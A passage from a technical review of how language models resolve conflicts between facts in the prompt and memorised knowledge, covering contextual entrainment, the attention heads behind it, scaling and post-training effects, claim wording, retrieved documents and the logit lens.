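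Counterfactual statements had a larger effect than true ones. On a question about Greece, "Japan is in Africa" raised the logit of "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raised the logit of "Asia", although neither statement mentions Greece.

### How entrainment differs from induction

An induction head needs a repeated prefix, so it cannot explain the result for random words, where no word comes before "Promotion" in the prompt. It could contribute to the gain in a related context such as the banana example, where "are" comes just before "white" and again just before the missing answer.

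Niu and colleagues also point out that induction works largely regardless of meaning, whereas false statements produce more entrainment than true ones. This is weaker evidence that entrainment has a separate mechanism, since both mechanisms could operate in prompts that contain whole sentences.

Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, found a similar effect when a word reappeared in different sentences. They used 21 words, each a plausible but unlikely ending for four sentences, such as "rash" for "James had to see his doctor about his". One to seven other completed sentences separated a word's appearances. By its fourth appearance, its log-probability had risen by 2.11 to 4.12 nats in seven base models and 0.61 to 1.85 in eight instruction-tuned ones. Some of this gain may come from the format, because later sentences also follow more completed examples.

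Instruction tuning doesn't always weaken the effect. In Niu and colleagues' data, a random word gained 4.33 in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and 4.01 in the base version.

### Finding the heads responsible

Niu and colleagues searched for the attention heads responsible for entrainment by attaching a switch to each of the 1,024 heads in the base Llama-3.1-8B model. The switch multiplies the head's output by one or zero before it enters the residual stream. There are too many combinations to test, and gradient descent, the usual training method, can't adjust a switch that has only two positions, so each switch has a score that training can change gradually. At every step, the method adds random noise to the score, converts the result to a number between zero and one, and rounds it to set the switch. It then uses the unrounded number to calculate how to change the score.

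The model's own parameters stay fixed while the scores change to minimise

loss = z(distractor) − z(correct) + λ × (expected share of heads switched off)

The last term keeps the set of heads small, and λ sets its weight. Niu and colleagues trained a separate mask (a set of switches) for each relation on 80 per cent of its facts, and tested it on facts they had not used to train or choose it.

The masks switched off between 30 and 110 heads, or roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the total, with 36 switched off for the capital questions. On those questions, the context raised the distractor's logit by 4.24 with all heads active, but by only 0.14 with the 36 heads off. Adding the context raised the distractor's average rank among all tokens from 1,757 to 38, and switching off the heads lowered it to 1,290. The correct answer ranked first throughout, so entrainment changed the scores considerably without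 making the model get any of these questions wrong.

Switching off the heads raised the correct answer's lead over the distractor above its level without the context. On the capital questions, the lead was 10.76 without the context, 7.69 with it, and 13.20 with the context and the heads off. The overshoot was greater for products and their makers, where switching off the heads raised the lead from 3.62 to 16.47, compared with about 9 without any context. This is predictable because the loss rewards any increase in the lead, even beyond the level without context.

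At least some of the heads seem to carry associations with the context as well as its literal words. After "The capital city of Germany is Moscow", the model ranked Berlin second for the capital of Nigeria, although Berlin was not in the prompt. Switching off the heads lowered Berlin to 53rd place and Moscow from fourth to 68th.

Switching off the capital heads had little effect on other abilities, lowering accuracy on spelling correction and translation from examples by about 0.2 to 3 percentage points. The exact set of heads is less certain. Five further searches each found 60 to 96 heads instead of 36, and any two of these sets shared 32 to 55 per cent of their combined members, compared with the 3 to 5 per cent expected for random sets. Niu and colleagues suggest that some heads may act as backups for others. The measured shift is a net effect because some heads lower the logits of words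 already in the prompt, which is known as copy suppression.

Niu and colleagues concluded that entrainment heads are specific to a relation, although switching off the capital heads also reduced entrainment for other relations. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, found that relations share heads much more. In the same Llama model, they searched for a set of 80 heads for each of 19 types of relation, such as an object's colour or an animal's category, and for a combined set of 80 using all types together. Of the heads in the combined set, 75 also appeared in at least one of the separate sets.

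They measured how much of the correct answer's lost lead each set of heads restored, counting only prompts where the distractor had reduced the lead by at least 0.5. The combined set restored 146 per cent of the loss on average, compared with 140 per cent for sets found on the relation itself. Random heads reduced the lead slightly further. In Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, too, different relations largely shared the same heads. Still, a set worked better on the relation it was found on than on others.

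Figures above 100 per cent again show that setting outputs to zero overcorrects. In a smaller test on 100 prompts, Zheng and Shi replaced the shared heads' outputs at the answer position with those from a run without the distractor. This restored 60 per cent of the lost lead, which is probably a better estimate of how much of the distractor's effect passes through these heads at that position.

### Opposite trends with model size

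*Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured entrainment in seven Cerebras-GPT models (111 million to 13 billion parameters) and six Pythia models (410 million to 12 billion). It used the same four kinds of context, but its example counterfactual statements are about the subject of the question. For example, "The capital of Germany is Munich" comes before "The capital of Germany is". This creates a knowledge conflict and also repeats the words that an induction head needs.

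They fitted a power law to the distractor's logit shift E as a function of the number of parameters N:

E(N) = a × N^b

The shift grows with model size when the exponent b is positive and shrinks when b is negative. A model ten times larger has a little under half the shift when b = −0.33 and about 1.7 times the shift when b = 0.22. The net shift in this table is the distractor's logit shift minus the correct answer's.

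| Context | Distractor's shift in Cerebras-GPT, 111M → 13B | Exponent, Cerebras-GPT | Exponent, Pythia | Net shift in Cerebras-GPT, 111M → 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 9.69 → 2.30 | −0.33 | −0.26 | 6.50 → 1.07 |
| Related | 7.06 → 3.90 | −0.14 | −0.09 | 5.71 → 0.55 |
| Irrelevant | 3.02 → 4.61 | +0.09 | +0.08 | 2.97 → 4.44 |
| Random | 0.82 → 1.97 | +0.22 | +0.16 | 0.73 → 2.18 |

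Kukreja and colleagues attribute the opposite signs to two tendencies that both strengthen with model size. Larger models are better at reproducing patterns from the prompt, which raises the logit of any word in the prompt. They are also better at filtering out content that conflicts with their stored knowledge. This filtering outweighs copying when the context is meaningful and doesn't operate when the context is meaningless.

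The exponents are based on raw logits, which can overstate how much a context favours the distractor. In Pythia-410M, related facts raised the distractor's logit from 6.80 to 11.58, but they also raised the correct answer's from 9.84 to 13.17, a gain about 70 per cent as large. The distractor's gain of 4.78 would make it about 120 times as probable relative to a token whose logit stayed the same, but it became only about four times as probable relative to the correct answer, because its net gain was 1.45.

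In Cerebras-GPT, the two groups of contexts still differ after this correction, but the net shift for counterfactual statements no longer declines steadily with model size. It falls from 6.50 to 1.11 between 111 million and 1.3 billion parameters, then stays at about that level up to 13 billion. Between 1.3 and 13 billion parameters, the distractor's own shift halves, from 4.54 to 2.30, but the correct answer's shift falls by just as much. Over this range, the raw logits therefore suggest that larger models are more resistant to false statements, but the logit difference shows almost no increase in resistance.

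In larger models, a random word gains more from appearing in the prompt but is less likely to displace the correct answer. With the random word in the prompt, the correct answer's lead over it increased from 5.54 in the smallest Cerebras-GPT model to 8.24 in the largest, because the lead without context grew faster than the random word's gain. Kukreja and colleagues' statement that larger models are worse at ignoring irrelevant tokens is therefore true of the shift, but not of the final ranking.

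The Pythia results are harder to check because the published logit differences don't match the published logits of the two tokens. In both sets of figures, the net effect of random and irrelevant contexts grows with model size and the net effect of counterfactual statements shrinks, though by different amounts. According to the token logits, a false statement raises the correct answer's logit more than the false answer's in models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, while the published differences still favour the false answer at every size. For related facts, the token logits show no steady trend.

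Other evidence supports the finding that copying increases with model size, at least in base models. In Niu and colleagues' data, a random word's net shift was 4.07 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 5.01 in the 13-billion version, while the net shift for related facts barely changed. Ren and Wang found that the gain from repeating a word increased with size in base Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The gain decreased with size in the instruction-tuned versions, so the trend for random words in Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, which are base models, may not apply to chat models.

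The filtering explanation is more speculative. Kukreja and colleagues describe irrelevant contexts as lacking propositional content, but their examples include "Dolphins are mammals", which is a true statement. The distinction seems to depend on whether the context bears on the question, not whether it has meaning. They also acknowledge that they did not examine the models' components, so the results don't establish that copying and filtering are separate mechanisms.

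### Entrainment of whole sentences

In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) asked whether a sentence becomes more likely as a complete reply when it appears in the prompt. They tested 26 models from seven families on LRE facts and on 135 opinion questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social and political attitudes. For each opinion question, GPT-5.4 wrote one supporting and one opposing statement.

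Their entrainment measure is the change in the average log-probability per token of the context sentence c when it appears before the question q:

E = mean of log p(cᵢ | c, q, c₁ … cᵢ₋₁) − mean of log p(cᵢ | q, c₁ … cᵢ₋₁)

If the prompt is "Paris is part of France. Which country is Tokyo in?", the measure is how much more likely the context makes the reply "Paris is part of France." The distraction measure is the same calculation for any other reply, such as "Tokyo is part of Japan." Despite its name, it can be positive, which means the context has made that reply more likely.

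Entrainment occurred on both datasets, including with false statements, and averaged about 2 nats per token on LRE in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The contexts also changed the models' answers. The base Llama-3.1-8B answered 79 per cent of LRE questions correctly without a context, 45 per cent after a true statement about another subject, and 22 per cent after a false statement about the subject of the question. The instruction-tuned version's accuracy fell less, from 79 per cent to 73 and 55 per cent. Accuracy can therefore fall sharply when entrainment occurs, although it did not on Niu and colleagues' questions about capitals.

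Liu and Chu found that entrainment generally decreased with model size. On the opinion questions, it fell from 3.91 nats per token in the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 3.35 in the 32-billion one. On LRE, it also fell for true statements but rose slightly for false ones. The distraction measure became more positive with size, so larger models gave a bigger boost to sentences not in the prompt. Liu and Chu suggest that larger models draw more on the topic and style of the context and less on its exact words.

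For true statements about another subject, this agrees with the decline that Kukreja and colleagues found. For false statements about the same subject, the two studies found opposite trends, and the sentence study has no equivalent of the random word. The two studies measure different things. After "The capital of Germany is", Munich competes directly with Berlin for the next token. In the sentence study, the score for "Tokyo is part of France." averages over every token, including "is", "part" and "of", and only "France" contradicts the model's knowledge.

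Scoring a sentence this way also repeats the sentence's opening words. After the second "Paris is part of", an induction head can predict "France" by copying the word that followed the same phrase earlier. The measure therefore mixes entrainment with induction at almost every token after the first.

The gain in sentence log-probability may shrink with model size because log-probability cannot exceed zero. A sentence whose tokens average −4 without the context can gain at most 4 nats per token. Larger models usually predict ordinary sentences better, which leaves less room for a gain even if they copy just as readily. A false ending may stay improbable however large the model is, which would explain why false statements don't follow the trend. Token logits have no such ceiling, so the shift for random words can grow with model size even as the gain for sentences shrinks.

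Liu and Chu also trained masks with a loss that stops rewarding changes once the model gives its own natural reply a higher probability than the context sentence. Masks for individual relations reduced average entrainment from 2.02 to 0.05 nats per token. They then selected the heads that at least half of a model's 16 masks switched off, which were 2 to 4 per cent of all heads. Switching off these heads reduced entrainment to 1.11, while switching off the same number of random heads had almost no effect. Switching off the selected heads also raised average accuracy with a distracting context from 61 to 64.5 per cent, but lowered accuracy without one by 2.3 points. Together with Zheng and Shi's results, this makes it likely that a shared group of heads produces much of the effect and that others contribute only for certain relations.

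### Controlling for the word itself

A rise in the in-context answer therefore needs a control in which the same word appears without the claim. For the Poland prompt, the control could be "London." before the question, or a sentence such as "The capital of Chile is London." The claim's own effect is then the difference between the two prompts:

effect of claim = [z(London) − z(Warsaw)] with the claim − [z(London) − z(Warsaw)] with the control

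In the invented example from the previous section, the false sentence raised London's logit minus Warsaw's from −5 to +0.5. Suppose adding just the word "London" raised it from −5 to −2. Then 3 of the 5.5 points would come from the word's presence and the other 2.5 from the claim that London is Poland's capital.

Testing whether a claim has an effect beyond repeating a word requires using the same word in a prompt with the claim and a prompt without it. In the 13-billion-parameter Cerebras-GPT model, random words had a net shift of 2.18, while false answers in statements about the question's subject had a net shift of only 1.07. These figures don't rule out an effect of the claims beyond repetition, because the words were different. Without any context, the random words were more than 10 logits below the correct answer and the false answers only about 2 below it, so their shifts may not be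 comparable.

The two controls also rule out different explanations. The single-word control measures the effect of the word's presence, but it doesn't repeat the wording that an induction head could use. The sentence about Chile keeps that wording and changes only the country, so it is the stricter test of whether the model has linked London to Poland. But it may also add its own effect, since false statements about other subjects cause more entrainment than true ones. Using both controls better shows how much of the rise depends on the claim.

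The single-word control has a precedent in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019), which put a wrong word and a question mark, such as "Talk?", before a sentence with a missing word. A control word can also change the logits of other answers. In an example from *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming* (2020), BERT, an earlier language model, was less likely to fill a gap with "bacon" when given the word "pork" than when given the unrelated word "meteorite". If "London" likewise lowered Warsaw's logit, the difference between the two cities' logits would rise by more than London's logit did, so both logits need checking in the control as well.

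## What decides whether the supplied fact beats the memorised one

A false sentence about Poland's capital can greatly raise London's logit and still leave Warsaw as the model's answer. Most researchers study when the supplied fact wins by counting answers instead of measuring logit shifts. The memorised rate is the share of prompts to which a model gives the memorised answer, and the in-context rate is the share to which it gives the in-context one. The two don't have to add up to 100 per cent, because a model may give some other answer.

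### Frequency and model size

Yu and colleagues expected models to keep the facts that appear most often in their training text. They could check this for Pythia because its training text, a collection called the Pile, is public. They counted how many of its 210 million documents contain each country's name, its capital's name, and both. They then sorted their 62,992 capital prompts into ten equal groups by each count.

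Models gave the memorised answer more often for countries that appeared more often in their training text. A well-known false capital such as Beijing displaced the memorised answer less often than an obscure one such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. Differences between countries can't explain this, since Yu and colleagues paired every country with every other country's capital. Larger models also gave the memorised answer more often, first for the most frequent countries and then for rarer ones. GPT-2 showed similar frequency effects, although its training text is not public, so Yu and colleagues had to use counts from the Pile.

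The largest model in Yu and colleagues' experiment had 2.8 billion parameters. Fouilhé and colleagues repeated it on 31 models with up to 32 billion, from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, and added five other relations from ParaConflict. Across all models and relations, the rank correlation between size and memorised rate was 0.53, so the trend holds in general, but it is much less regular within some families. In Pythia, the memorised rate for capitals, averaged over ten frequency groups, rises from 3 per cent in the smallest model to a peak of 64 per cent at 2.8 billion parameters, then drops to 34 per cent at 6.9 billion and recovers only to 44 per cent at 12 billion.

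The frequency effect held for 17 of the 31 models, including every Pythia model except the smallest. In Pythia-12B, the memorised rate rose from 10.9 per cent for the rarest countries to 74.5 per cent for the most frequent. Fouilhé and colleagues counted an effect as present if the rank correlation across countries was at least 0.3 and the memorised rate was at least 5 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of countries than for the rarest tenth. They estimated each country's frequency from a general word list because the training data of Qwen3 and Ministral-3 are not public.

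In Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B the correlation was close to zero. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that even rare countries may have appeared often enough in these models' training text for frequency to stop mattering, since that text had 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia. Alternatively, the word list may be a poor guide to Qwen3's training text. A simpler explanation for Qwen3-14B is that its memorised rate was below 2.5 per cent in every group, which left almost no room for a difference. The base version of the same model is better evidence that the effect can disappear, because its rate stayed between 21 and 32 per cent in all ten groups.

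### Facts the model never learned

Because some models never learned the facts in the test, a low memorised rate doesn't have to mean that they are easy to override. Roughly,

memorised rate = share of facts the model knows × share of known facts it keeps

Suppose one model knows 10 per cent of a set of facts and another knows 60 per cent, and false statements override half of the facts each model knows. Their memorised rates would be 5 and 30 per cent, although the models are equally easy to override.

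Larger models probably give more memorised answers partly because they have memorised more facts. When Fouilhé and colleagues left out the false statement, recall across the six relations rose from 13 per cent in the smallest Pythia model to 53 per cent in the largest, and from 28 to 64 per cent in the Qwen3 base models. The correlation between model size and memorised rate was about 0.8 for athletes' sports, book authors, company founders and company headquarters, but only 0.48 for capitals and 0.43 for official languages, which even fairly small models can recall.

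Fouilhé and colleagues also found that when the prompt contained no false statement, small models gave the right answer a higher probability than a random alternative in at least half the cases, even for relations where they never produced the right answer. They take this as a sign of some stored knowledge, but it is a weak one, because guessing between two answers would also be right half the time.

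### Post-training

Post-training usually teaches a base model to follow instructions, hold conversations or reason at length. It can also change how often the model keeps a memorised answer, but the direction depends on the model. Compared with the base models, the memorised rate averaged over the six relations was 20.9 points higher in Ministral-3 Instruct, 5.0 points lower in Ministral-3 Reasoning and 12.7 points lower in post-trained Qwen3. Individual results vary more. On book authors, post-training raised the rate by 61.6 points in the 8-billion-parameter Ministral-3 Instruct and lowered it by 59.8 points in the Qwen3 model of the same size.

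Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model the same raw text, without the formatting chat models normally receive, and counted only the first ten tokens of the reply. This makes the comparison with base models cleaner but tests chat and reasoning models under conditions unlike their normal use.

Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, found a consistent direction in three smaller models. They used ParaConflict facts with single-token answers and presented each false claim either as one sentence or as a fluent passage. These are the in-context rates before and after instruction tuning:

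| Model | One false sentence, base → tuned | False passage, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% → 26.3% | 98.3% → 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% → 22.0% | 100% → 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% → 36.9% | 99.7% → 99.2% |

Instruction tuning is supposed to make models do what users ask, but Pandere and colleagues point out that rejecting a short, unsupported falsehood is a reasonable response. This resistance nearly disappears when the same falsehood comes with some elaboration. Across the two studies, tuning moved Qwen-2.5-3B towards memorised answers, while post-training moved most Qwen3 models away from them, so even models from one developer don't support a general rule about post-training.

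### The wording of the question

Rewording the question can matter more than changing the model. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false sentence fixed and varied the end of the prompt. They used the original question and four unfinished sentences: "The capital of Poland is", "Poland's capital is", "I learned that the capital of Poland is" and "Of course, the capital of Poland is".

With the original question, Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised answer in 2,000 prompts. It gave that answer 71 per cent of the time with the plain unfinished sentence and 95 per cent of the time with "Of course". The gap between the two most different wordings was 90 percentage points in Pythia-12B and over 80 in some Ministral-3 models, but at most 16 in GPT-2.

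Simple induction can't explain the Qwen3-14B result. It would favour London after the plain unfinished sentence, which repeats the false statement's opening, but the question led the model to answer London. "Of course" may signal that the answer is common knowledge, but Fouilhé and colleagues say they don't know which features of the wording cause the differences. The result also weakens their finding that frequency has no effect in Qwen3-14B, because they tested for it with the one wording that almost always led this model to give the in-context answer.

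### The text around the false statement

Replacing the single false sentence with ParaConflict's fluent passage raised the in-context rate in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points (range 1 to 57). The smallest increases were in GPT-2, whose rates were already around 90 per cent. The largest was in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, which went from 39 to 97 per cent.

Unlike a single sentence, a passage repeats and rephrases the false answer, as Pandere and colleagues note, so models may not be responding only to coherent evidence. Repetition alone has a strong effect. When Fouilhé and colleagues stated the false sentence twice, every Pythia model preferred the in-context answer in 85 to 97 per cent of prompts.

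A passage is also longer than a single sentence. To test the effect of length, they put a paragraph about plant cells between the false sentence and the question. In Pythia-2.8B, 128 tokens of this text raised the in-context rate from 29 to 93 per cent, about as much as a relevant passage might. In the two smallest Pythia models, the rate fell as the text got longer. It also fell in many models from other families, by 28 points in Qwen3-4B and by 39 in the 3-billion-parameter Ministral-3 base model. The effect of passages therefore holds across more models than the effect of length, although length may account for some of it in the larger Pythia models.

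The position of the extra text also matters. In Pythia-2.8B, moving the false sentence from before the plant-cell paragraph to right before the question lowered the in-context rate from 92.5 to 40.7 per cent, the opposite of what would happen if models simply gave more weight to recent text. Text on the same topic as the question had a different effect from plant biology. When Fouilhé and colleagues filled the gap between the false sentence and the question with true statements about other countries' capitals, the in-context rate generally fell as they added more.

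### How the claim is expressed

In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) expressed a false version of each of 3,462 facts in 19 ways, which gave 65,778 claims. Some were direct statements. Others were commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), questions, rumours, reports of what someone believes, or sentences in the tone of a social media post or a poem.

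After each claim, the model answered two questions, such as whether Paris is the capital of France and whether London is. It counted as following the claim only if it answered no to the first and yes to the second. This guards against counting models that tend to give the same answer to every question. Du, Kümpel and colleagues also dropped facts that a model got wrong without the claim, so that errors it would have made anyway weren't counted as effects of the claim. They tested 18 Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models and analysed the 16 that got enough of the facts right.

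Claims in a child-directed tone ranked most persuasive overall, followed by commands. Formal wording, appeals to authority, suppositions and emotional appeals also ranked significantly higher than chance. Counterfactual conditionals, reports of someone's belief, hedged claims and questions ranked significantly lower. These rankings are averages across models, so they don't show how large the differences are. They also don't always measure belief, since a model given "Suppose London is the capital of France" may say that London is the capital just because it is answering within the supposition.

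In Llama 3 and Gemma 3, larger models generally followed false claims less often. Because the analysis covers only known facts, this suggests the size effect isn't entirely due to larger models having memorised more facts. The instruction-tuned Qwen3 models followed false claims at a high rate at every size. Instruction tuning mostly reduced the rate. The main exception was Qwen3-8B, whose tuned version followed false claims 18.1 percentage points more often than its base version. This agrees with Fouilhé and colleagues' results for Qwen3.

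*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) compares the same false claim presented with high and low authority. Qwen2.5-7B chose the colour in the prompt in 90 per cent of cases after "The grass is definitely purple", but in only 14 per cent after "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple". Changing the speaker's own confidence from "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" changed the rate by only about 1 percentage point.

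This effect also depends on the rest of the prompt. On questions about countries, Shih and colleagues found a 45-point difference between high and low authority. The difference shrank to 12 points when they added sentences with no new information, equating each thing with itself and telling the model to output each answer unchanged. On questions about states, the difference shrank from 49 to 6.5 points.

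### Three kinds of conflict

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that published results disagree because researchers have studied different situations. In one earlier study, by Longpre and colleagues, models kept their memorised answer about 47 per cent of the time. In another, by Xie and colleagues, they followed the document about 96 per cent of the time. The framework divides conflicts into three situations, or regimes, and predicts what matters most in each:

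- The prompt contains a document and a question. The quality of the document should matter most, and it should make little difference how well the model knows the fact.
- The model has already given its own answer when the contradicting document appears. Here the strength of the memorised fact should matter most.
- The instructions say whether to use the document or the model's own knowledge. The instructions should then decide the answer.

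The test used 450 questions about Wikidata facts from the PopQA dataset, divided into three equal groups by their subjects' Wikipedia page views. The document was a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. To test the effect of a prior answer, Jeripity Venkata first asked the question, left the model's reply in the conversation, and then wrote that a new source disagreed. The instruction test used 100 of the questions. Including the baseline runs, the test made 9,970 calls to five models. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence, with arrows running from the least to the most viewed subjects.

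| Model | Document alone | After the model's own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 → 99 | 95 → 72 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99 → 99 | 95 → 71 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97 → 97 | 96 → 95 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97 → 94 | 64 → 43 | 71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95 → 72 | 85 → 54 | 51 |

The predictions held for most models. With the document alone, popularity made almost no difference except in Llama. Llama's resistance was partly due to absurd false answers in the documents, such as an Assyrian king from about 1800 BC as the father of the US senator Rand Paul. After a model had given its own answer, popularity had a clear effect in four models and barely any in Gemini. Instructions had the largest effect. All five models followed the false sentence in every case when told to use only the document, compared with 6 to 71 per cent of cases when told to use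 their own knowledge.

The way the prompt presented the model's earlier answer also mattered. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 98 per cent of the time when Jeripity Venkata told it in a single message what it had said before, and 84 per cent of the time when its earlier answer appeared in the conversation as its own turn. Both prompts contain the memorised answer, so the presence of the word alone can't explain the difference.

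Two parts of the framework have less support. The experiment never varied the quality of the document, so the prediction about quality rests on the earlier studies. The effect of popularity may also partly reflect whether the model could answer the question correctly without a document. The models did so for 40 to 62 per cent of the questions, and the statistical analysis did not control for this. When a single message stated the earlier answer, Llama followed the false sentence in 83 per cent of the cases it had originally got wrong and 57 per cent of those it had got right.

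*Task Matters* (2025) found that conflicts between the prompt and the model's own knowledge do little harm on tasks that need hardly any knowledge, but substantially lower performance on tasks that depend on it. Jeripity Venkata reports that, in that work, a plausible conflicting document lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 89.2 to 33.7 per cent on tasks that require its own knowledge.

### Real documents

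Most of these experiments add a false statement to the prompt and test whether it displaces a true memorised fact, but in practice people usually add documents to correct or update what a model has learned. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) tested this use on six question-answering datasets. They asked each question without a document, kept the cases in which the model's answer was wrong and contradicted the document, and asked again with the document.

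Llama 2, Mistral and Mixtral rarely repeated their old answer, doing so in between 0.1 and 6.2 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. They much more often misread the document and gave a new wrong answer. On average, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave the right answer in 77 per cent of cases, kept its old answer in 1.6 per cent, and gave a new wrong answer in 21 per cent.

These low figures aren't directly comparable with those for invented conflicts. A model may favour a wrong answer less strongly than a right one, which may make the wrong answer easier to replace. Kortukov and colleagues' example prompt also tells the model to extract the answer from the context, and Jeripity Venkata's results show how much such an instruction can affect the model's answer.

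A model was more likely to keep its original answer if that answer also appeared in the document. For example, when asked for the main performer at the Super Bowl 50 halftime show, the model originally answered Beyoncé. The document names Coldplay as the headline act but also mentions her. Across the six datasets, the original answer appeared in the document in 32 to 88 per cent of the cases in which Llama 2 kept it, compared with 5 to 28 per cent of all cases.

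Kortukov and colleagues then added the old answer to the prompt after the words "Unrelated text". On one dataset, Natural Questions, this raised the share of cases in which Llama 2 kept the old answer from 1.4 to 12.5 per cent. They call this parametric bias, meaning that the model's memory interferes with its use of the prompt. Contextual entrainment could produce the same result, since appearing in the prompt tends to make any word more probable and the old answer was already likely. Adding a different wrong answer in the same place would have helped separate the two explanations, but they report no such control.

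*A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) examines the text that a search actually returns. Retrieval-augmented generation means looking up documents and adding them to a prompt. The paper's dataset, DRUID, has 5,490 pairs, each matching one of 1,329 claims from fact-checking websites with a passage from the web. Annotators marked whether each passage supports the claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it. About half of the retrieved passages had no clear position or too little information.

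Llama 3.1 8B's own judgement conflicted with 58 per cent of the retrieved passages that supported a claim, and with 97 per cent of the supporting statements in CounterFact. Hagström and colleagues describe conflicts as rare in retrieved text. That seems too strong for passages that take a clear position, though synthetic datasets do contain far more conflicts.

They measured the use of a passage from the probabilities that the model gave to "True", "False" and "None" as verdicts on the claim. For each word, they divided the change in probability by the largest change possible in that direction:

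Δ = (p with passage − p without) / (1 − p without), if the probability rises

Δ = (p with passage − p without) / p without, if it falls

The score is the average of the three values, after reversing the sign for the words that should become less likely. Suppose a passage refutes a claim and changes the probability of "False" from 0.3 to 0.65, "True" from 0.5 to 0.25 and "None" from 0.2 to 0.1. Each probability has moved half as far as it could in the right direction, so the score is 0.5. A negative score means the model moved away from what the passage supports.

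On the invented datasets, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B used supporting text much more than refuting text, which often had negative scores. On DRUID, negative scores were uncommon, and supporting passages had less effect than in the invented data. No single property of a passage, including its similarity to the claim and its references to outside sources, predicted its use well. Passages from fact-checking websites had more influence, possibly because they discuss the claim directly and assertively. These are correlations in two models, so they don't show which feature of those passages explains their greater influence.

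Controlled experiments can identify real effects, such as that of calling something a rumour. But an effect that is large in otherwise identical sentences may be hard to detect in web pages that also differ in length, clarity and relevance. The effect of model size also depends on the setting. Augenstein reports that larger models are on average better at using context in tests that include retrieved evidence, although larger models also reject isolated false statements more often. Larger models may be better at telling useful evidence from a bare assertion, which would explain both findings, but neither experiment tests this.

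### Facts that change over time

Marjanović and colleagues found that changing facts were harder to update through the prompt than unchanging ones in Mistral and Qwen2, as well as in Llama 2. In Mistral, contexts changed the answer to the one they supported in 52 per cent of cases for changing facts and 71 per cent for unchanging ones. In Qwen2, the rates were 45 and 61 per cent. Among Llama 2's changing facts, the study's persuasion score had a correlation of −0.27 with the number of Wikidata edits to a fact, and a weaker one of 0.10 with the subject's popularity. All the predictors together explained only 14 per cent of the variation in the score.

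They suggest that a model has seen several competing answers to questions about changing facts during training, which makes a new answer harder to establish. It may also be harder because the replacement answers had further to rise. In their data, these answers were less probable for changing facts than for unchanging ones before the models saw any context. The models also answered only 7 to 13 per cent of the questions correctly without context, so most of the answers that resisted correction were already wrong.

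Jeripity Venkata tested whether the number of edits had an effect on the PopQA questions and found none after controlling for popularity. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because PopQA mostly covers stable facts, such as who directed a film, and the analysis counted edits to everything about a subject, not just to the fact in question. It is still uncertain whether changeability itself makes facts resistant to new information in the prompt.

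### What belongs to the model and what to the prompt

In Fouilhé and colleagues' data, the ranking of models by how often they give the in-context answer can reverse from one prompt to another, which is evidence against models having a general tendency to prefer memory or context. With a single false sentence, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model gave the in-context answer in 39 per cent of cases, the lowest rate of all 31 models. With a passage, its rate was 97 per cent, among the highest. The smallest Ministral-3 Instruct model gave the in-context answer in 67 per cent of cases with the sentence and 71 per cent with the passage, the lowest passage rate of all.

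Some findings are about the models themselves. The number of capitals or authors a model can name when nothing in the prompt conflicts with the answer reflects its training, although the exact figure varies with the question. On average, larger models keep more of their memorised answers when the prompt contains a short false statement, and this trend appears in several model families and with several kinds of claim. A fluent false passage also had more effect than a single false sentence in every model that Fouilhé and colleagues tested.

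The memorised rate depends on both the model and the prompt. Qwen3-14B follows a false sentence about a capital when the prompt ends with a question, but rejects the same sentence when the prompt ends with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". A comparison between two models should use several wordings and include only facts that both models know. Explanations of what happens inside a network also need checking across wordings, because a component that makes London more likely after one wording may not do so after another.

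## Reading the prediction layer by layer

The output logits show whether London or Warsaw has won, but not how the choice developed inside the network. To follow it, researchers take the residual stream at an earlier layer and convert it into token scores, as if the model had stopped there. The simplest method is the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. On the Poland prompt it has four steps:

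1. Run the model and save the residual stream at the last position, the colon after "A", after every layer.
2. Apply the model's final layer normalisation to each saved vector.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token.
4. Apply the softmax function and read off the log-probabilities of London and Warsaw.

At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's actual prediction. It needs no training because it uses only the model's own parameters. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a 12-layer model reads the sequence A B C A B, and the lens may show C entering the 20 highest-scoring tokens at layer 6 and later ranking first.

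For a knowledge conflict, the useful quantity is the layer gap:

gap(ℓ) = log P(in-context answer at layer ℓ) − log P(memorised answer at layer ℓ)

A positive gap favours the in-context answer. It equals the logit difference at that layer:

gap(ℓ) = [u(London) − u(Warsaw)]·norm(h(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ. The gap measures the stream only along the difference between the two cities' unembedding vectors. Any part of the stream perpendicular to that direction affects the gap only through the rescaling.

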